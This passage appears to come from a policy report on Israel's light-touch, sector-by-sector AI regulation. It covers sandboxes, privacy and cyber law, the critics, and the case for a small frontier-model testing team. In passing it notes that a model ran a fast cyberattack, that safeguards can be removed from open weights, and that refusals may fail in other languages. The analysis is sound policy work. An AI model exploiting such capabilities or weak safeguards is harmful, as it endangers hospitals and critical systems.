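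Acting on a warning would be easier than testing. The National Cyber Directorate could tell organizations which defenses to strengthen first. The Health Ministry could press hospitals to fix known flaws, and other regulators could do the same in their fields, with advice from the Knowledge Center. Officials who buy AI tools for the ministries could refuse to offer the new model. That would keep ministries from relying on it too early, but it wouldn't stop an attacker abroad from using it, and no Israeli body could stop an American company from releasing it.

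Speed would matter because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while a hospital may need weeks to update its systems safely. The published plans do not specify which official would decide that a new model is dangerous enough to justify that disruption. The prime minister could decide quickly in an emergency, but without a standing team that had tested earlier models and knew how the new one compared.

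If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, anyone can download and run it. Israeli testers would no longer need permission, and they could remove the safeguards themselves, possibly using the national supercomputer. Attackers could remove them too, and the developer could not withdraw the model once it was published. The American testing framework also excludes open models, so Israel could not count on the US government having checked this one before its release.

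## Is light regulation the right choice for Israel?

Israel has no general AI law, and the ministries responsible for AI have advised against passing one for now. The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology explained why in *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the English summary of a policy it wrote with the Justice Ministry. The ministries call their approach Responsible Innovation and argue that supporting new technology and holding its makers accountable can reinforce each other.

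### The 2023 policy

The ministries prefer sectoral regulation, in which each field's regulator decides whether AI in that field needs new rules. The alternative is a horizontal law covering AI in all fields.

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, and the model marks down applicants from certain postal codes. A postal code can stand in for ethnicity or income, so the model may discriminate without using either. The banking regulator would first find out how banks use such models and whether consumer or privacy law already covers the problem. If not, it would weigh the risk against the benefits and prefer a mild tool, such as a voluntary standard. It would also look at foreign rules, so that Israeli companies would not face a requirement that exists nowhere else.

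The ministries expected rules to develop gradually, through pilot projects and supervised trials, and wanted officials to reconsider from time to time whether Israel needed an AI law that applied across sectors.

They also recommended six non-binding ethical principles. One is that AI should promote growth and Israeli leadership in innovation. The Israel Tech Policy Institute remarked in *Israel's New AI Policy* that this is closer to a goal than an ethical principle.

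The policy covers only the private sector, and most of it concerns harm from particular uses of AI. Its safety discussion covers technical faults and attacks on AI systems, rather than what an attacker could do with a very capable model. The ministries foresaw later work on frontier AI, but the government's 2025 program did not address the most severe risks.

### How an Israeli sandbox works

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time so that a company can try out a product under supervision. *Nascent regulatory sandbox frameworks for AI in Israel* (Cahane and Sierra, 2025) describes a good example, Israel's rules for self-driving vehicles. Traffic regulations required drivers to keep control of the steering wheel and limited registration to vehicles that met international standards, which did not exist for autonomous vehicles.

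In 2022 the Knesset let transport officials waive rules like these for trials. To get a permit, a company must be registered in Israel, meet cybersecurity conditions and run a continuously staffed control center. It must also report safety incidents. Permits last three years. Officials can extend them to a total of nine years, and can also suspend or cancel them. An autonomous bus received one of these permits to run a regular route on a public road in the northern city of Nahariya.

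In January 2025 the Justice Ministry published a guide to designing regulatory sandboxes in any field. The OECD's *Legal Guide for Designing Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) lists it as non-binding. Under the guide, the regulator decides whether a product suits a trial, then sets a plan with conditions and limits. It monitors the trial and afterwards chooses whether to extend it, end it, approve the product under existing rules or change the rules.

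Health officials are now trying this with AI. In July 2026 the Innovation Authority and the Health Ministry chose three companies for a health sandbox, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Launch of One of the First Regulatory Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One of them, Pulsenmore, is developing a system to analyze ultrasound scans that pregnant women take at home. The company hopes the system will be able to make clinical decisions without a doctor interpreting every routine scan.

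The Authority's call for proposals, *Regulatory Sandbox for Breakthrough AI Technologies in Healthcare* (2026), offers participants money as well as guidance. The Authority's job is to help such companies succeed, so the Health Ministry's independence is important.

EU sandboxes serve a different purpose. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that applies across sectors, requires member states to set them up, partly to help companies comply with the act, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). Member states now have until August 2, 2027, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the act but remain liable for damage to other people, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*.

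Israel has no AI law, so its sandboxes mostly relax older rules on subjects such as traffic and finance. Cahane and Sierra argue that this may work better for easing regulation than for controlling new risks. They see more promise in a "reverse sandbox", where a regulator tries out restrictions on a technology that has none. A health regulator could, for example, let hospitals use a new AI agent only on an isolated network for six months before writing permanent rules.

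It is too early to know how well the Israeli approach works. Of the three frameworks that Cahane and Sierra examined, only the one for vehicles was in operation. The government published a bill for a financial sandbox in January 2021, and almost five years later the Knesset still had not passed it. Sandboxes also need staff, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh their benefits.

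### What has become binding since 2023?

Very little of the 2023 policy has become law. *Artificial Intelligence Law in Israel* (Azaria, Brook and colleagues, 2025) found no AI legislation in force and two proposals, one of which would amend the Penal Code to deal with deepfakes. In June 2026 a Knesset committee began debating mandatory labels for deepfakes in election advertising, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat.

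The most important binding rules come from the privacy law of 1981, which applies to AI systems that process personal data. An amendment that took effect on August 14, 2025 strengthened the law's enforcement, according to Nemko Digital's *AI Regulation Israel*. Israel's privacy regulator also issued draft guidance on AI in February 2025. The law could help a patient whose medical records end up in a training dataset, but it does not address whether a model can hack the hospital's computer systems.

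Israel signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on September 5, 2024. It has not ratified the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, and the database listed no date for its entry into force.

Israel could ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty and still regulate by sector. The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) allows either specific or horizontal (cross-sector) measures. Each country must apply the treaty to its public authorities but can choose how to address risks from private companies. Each country must also adopt measures to assess and reduce AI risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate".

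But the treaty excludes national defense, lets countries exempt national security work and mostly leaves out systems still in development. It would probably help someone challenging a ministry's automated decision more than it would help an official trying to test a frontier model before release.

A cybersecurity bill could matter more for frontier risk. It would set cyber defense duties for essential organizations and for providers of digital and hosting services, and the Knesset approved its first reading on June 8, 2026, according to Gornitzky's *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026). If the bill did not pass before the October election, its future depends on the new coalition.

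### The arguments for a light touch

High-tech's share of GDP is nearly twice as large in Israel as in the United States, according to an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A law that drove AI companies abroad would therefore harm Israel more than it would harm most countries. Startups would suffer most, because they would need much the same legal advice as Google with far less revenue to pay for it.

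This is a good reason to avoid costly rules for ordinary AI companies. It is a much weaker reason to avoid rules for frontier models, since few Israeli companies build them. Having no rules can also hold a company back. The Innovation Authority says that medical AI that acts on its own has no comprehensive regulatory framework in Israel or most other countries, and the health sandbox is meant to help create one. Pulsenmore, for example, needs regulators to work out how they could approve its system.

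Supporters of light regulation can also point out that detailed rules age quickly. The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, about 17 months after its adoption. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Israel might take much longer to correct a mistake in its rules. The Israel Tech Policy Institute noted that the government had been promoting changes to the privacy law in narrow steps since 2011.

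But a country that legislates slowly also needs to start early. Amir Cahane, a legal scholar and former researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute, agreed in 2022 that it was too soon for an Israeli AI law, but he criticized the draft policy for not preparing for one.

The EU's experience also shows that lawmakers can update a detailed law to address new harms. The same July changes banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. A law on frontier models could also be short. If it required developers to report severe risks without specifying how to test for them, there would be less in it to go out of date.

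Exporters have a more practical objection. An Israeli company that sells AI in Europe has to follow the EU's rules anyway, and a different Israeli law would give it a second set of requirements. The IAPP article predicts that contracts with foreign clients will do more than government policy to make Israeli companies use AI responsibly.

Relying on foreign rules works best for exports. A system sold only to Israeli schools or employers may never have to meet a foreign client's standards. Israel also does not control those rules, and when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, the delay applied to Israeli exporters too. If Israel adopted its own rules, it could avoid most of the extra paperwork by accepting proof of compliance with EU rules. That would fit the 2023 policy, which calls for consistency with leading countries.

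The most convincing argument for light regulation is that Israeli law would have little effect on models built abroad. If Israel required a license for each frontier model, an American developer could leave Israel out of the launch. Israeli hospitals and security companies would then have no access to the model, while attackers elsewhere would still be using it.

However, Israel can regulate the organizations that use AI within its borders. Regulators could require a bank to limit what an AI agent can do on its network, or a hospital to have a plan for switching to another system. The cybersecurity bill takes this approach, putting duties on organizations the state can reach. Israel also has reason to learn about dangerous models early, because it lacks control over developers and may only be able to prepare.

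### What do the critics object to?

Most of the published criticism is about spending or rights. The main criticism of the state's investment comes from the State Comptroller's November 2024 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. The Comptroller found that by the end of 2023 the government had committed only NIS 220 million of the roughly NIS 550 million approved for the AI program's first phase. For high-performance computing, it had committed NIS 30 million of NIS 270 million. Universities received about 50 scholarships, although an expert committee had recommended about 1,000.

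The Comptroller also found that Israel had no approved long-term strategy and no body in charge of the whole effort. The government has since set up the National AI Directorate and approved a broader program, so part of this criticism is out of date.

Only one of the 14 main failings in the audit's summary concerns regulation. The Comptroller found that the government had not approved the 2023 policy by the end of the audit in March 2024, and warned that a lack of regulation created risks to privacy, equality and human dignity. The Comptroller told the ministries to consider either horizontal legislation like the EU's or sectoral regulation like that of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

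Other critics focus on rights and on whether anyone will enforce the policy. Cahane objected that the 2022 draft did not ban any uses of AI outright. He feared that Israeli companies could develop the kinds of systems the EU had proposed to ban, and that public authorities could later use them. Cahane and Sierra worry that sectoral regulation may neglect human oversight and algorithmic accountability, which matter in every field.

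The Israel Tech Policy Institute accepted that soft rules could work for a time, but not in the long term. It also criticized the policy for omitting the public sector and noted that the new Knowledge Center had not yet received the funding it needed. According to the IAPP article, the center can advise regulators but cannot make decisions for them, and some regulators may lack the skills to write AI guidance or the legal authority to enforce it.

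The policy's main weakness is probably enforcement. Soft rules can work if a capable regulator checks what companies do and can impose stricter rules when the soft ones fail. If the regulator has neither the staff nor the power to do this, a company loses little by ignoring the soft rules.

Karine Nahon led the ethics and regulation group of the national initiative that began in 2018. The Israel Tech Policy Institute says the ministries' policy drew partly on the group's 2019 conclusions. According to Cahane and Sierra, the group recommended that regulators explore sandboxes.

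Little of the criticism addresses frontier risk. The Comptroller calls for regulation to protect the state and its citizens from misuse of AI, but the audit's summary does not discuss dangerous capabilities or a safety institute. Neither do the articles by Cahane, Cahane and Sierra, the Israel Tech Policy Institute and the IAPP.

These five texts are only part of the Israeli debate, which also includes Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute and David Manheim, whose organization ALTER works on catastrophic risks. The texts date from 2022 to 2025, before the British tests in which AI models broke into a well-defended network. The lack of discussion of frontier risk in them is only weak evidence that the risk is unimportant, but it suggests that these critics were not pressing the government to address it.

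### Would a safety institute fit with light regulation?

A country can regulate AI lightly and still have a safety institute. The United Kingdom has relied on sectoral regulators while running the best-known institute. The United States and Australia, the Comptroller's other examples of sectoral regulation, have also taken part in the international network of institutes. An institute can test models and publish warnings without licensing anyone, so Israel could create one without passing an AI law.

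An institute might make light regulation work better. Under the 2023 policy, regulators are supposed to match their rules to the risk, but a hospital regulator cannot easily judge how much a new model has increased the danger of a cyberattack. The institute could give every regulator that information.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At an assumed NIS 1 million per specialist per year, including equipment, a team of 15 would cost the state NIS 15 million a year, or 0.5% of the NIS 3 billion that Globes reported as the National AI Directorate's 2026 budget. A full institute with secure laboratories and biologists would cost much more.

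Finding testers would be harder, because Israel has a shortage of AI specialists. Hiring them could take experts away from the National Cyber Directorate, where they might do more good fixing weak hospital networks. Even a strong team might not get access to unreleased models, because Israel could offer developers little that Britain or the United States does not already provide.

Relying on foreign tests is therefore a sensible starting point. A British finding that a model can hack a certain kind of network is also true in Israel, and Israeli officials can read it for free. Repeating the whole test would often waste scarce staff time.

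British testers have no particular reason to examine Israeli problems, and foreign institutes can delay a report or keep the most useful details for their own governments. A safeguard that makes a model refuse a dangerous request in English may fail in Hebrew or Arabic, and Israeli testers could check that on the model's public version without special access. They could also build simulations of the systems that Israeli hospitals and water companies use.

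A small testing team looks like a better first step than a full institute. It could start with cyber risks, working with the National Cyber Directorate, and help the Knowledge Center explain foreign results to regulators. It would also give Israel something to offer foreign institutes in return for unpublished findings. The case for a full institute would be much stronger if those institutes stopped sharing their work or if developers agreed to give Israel early access.
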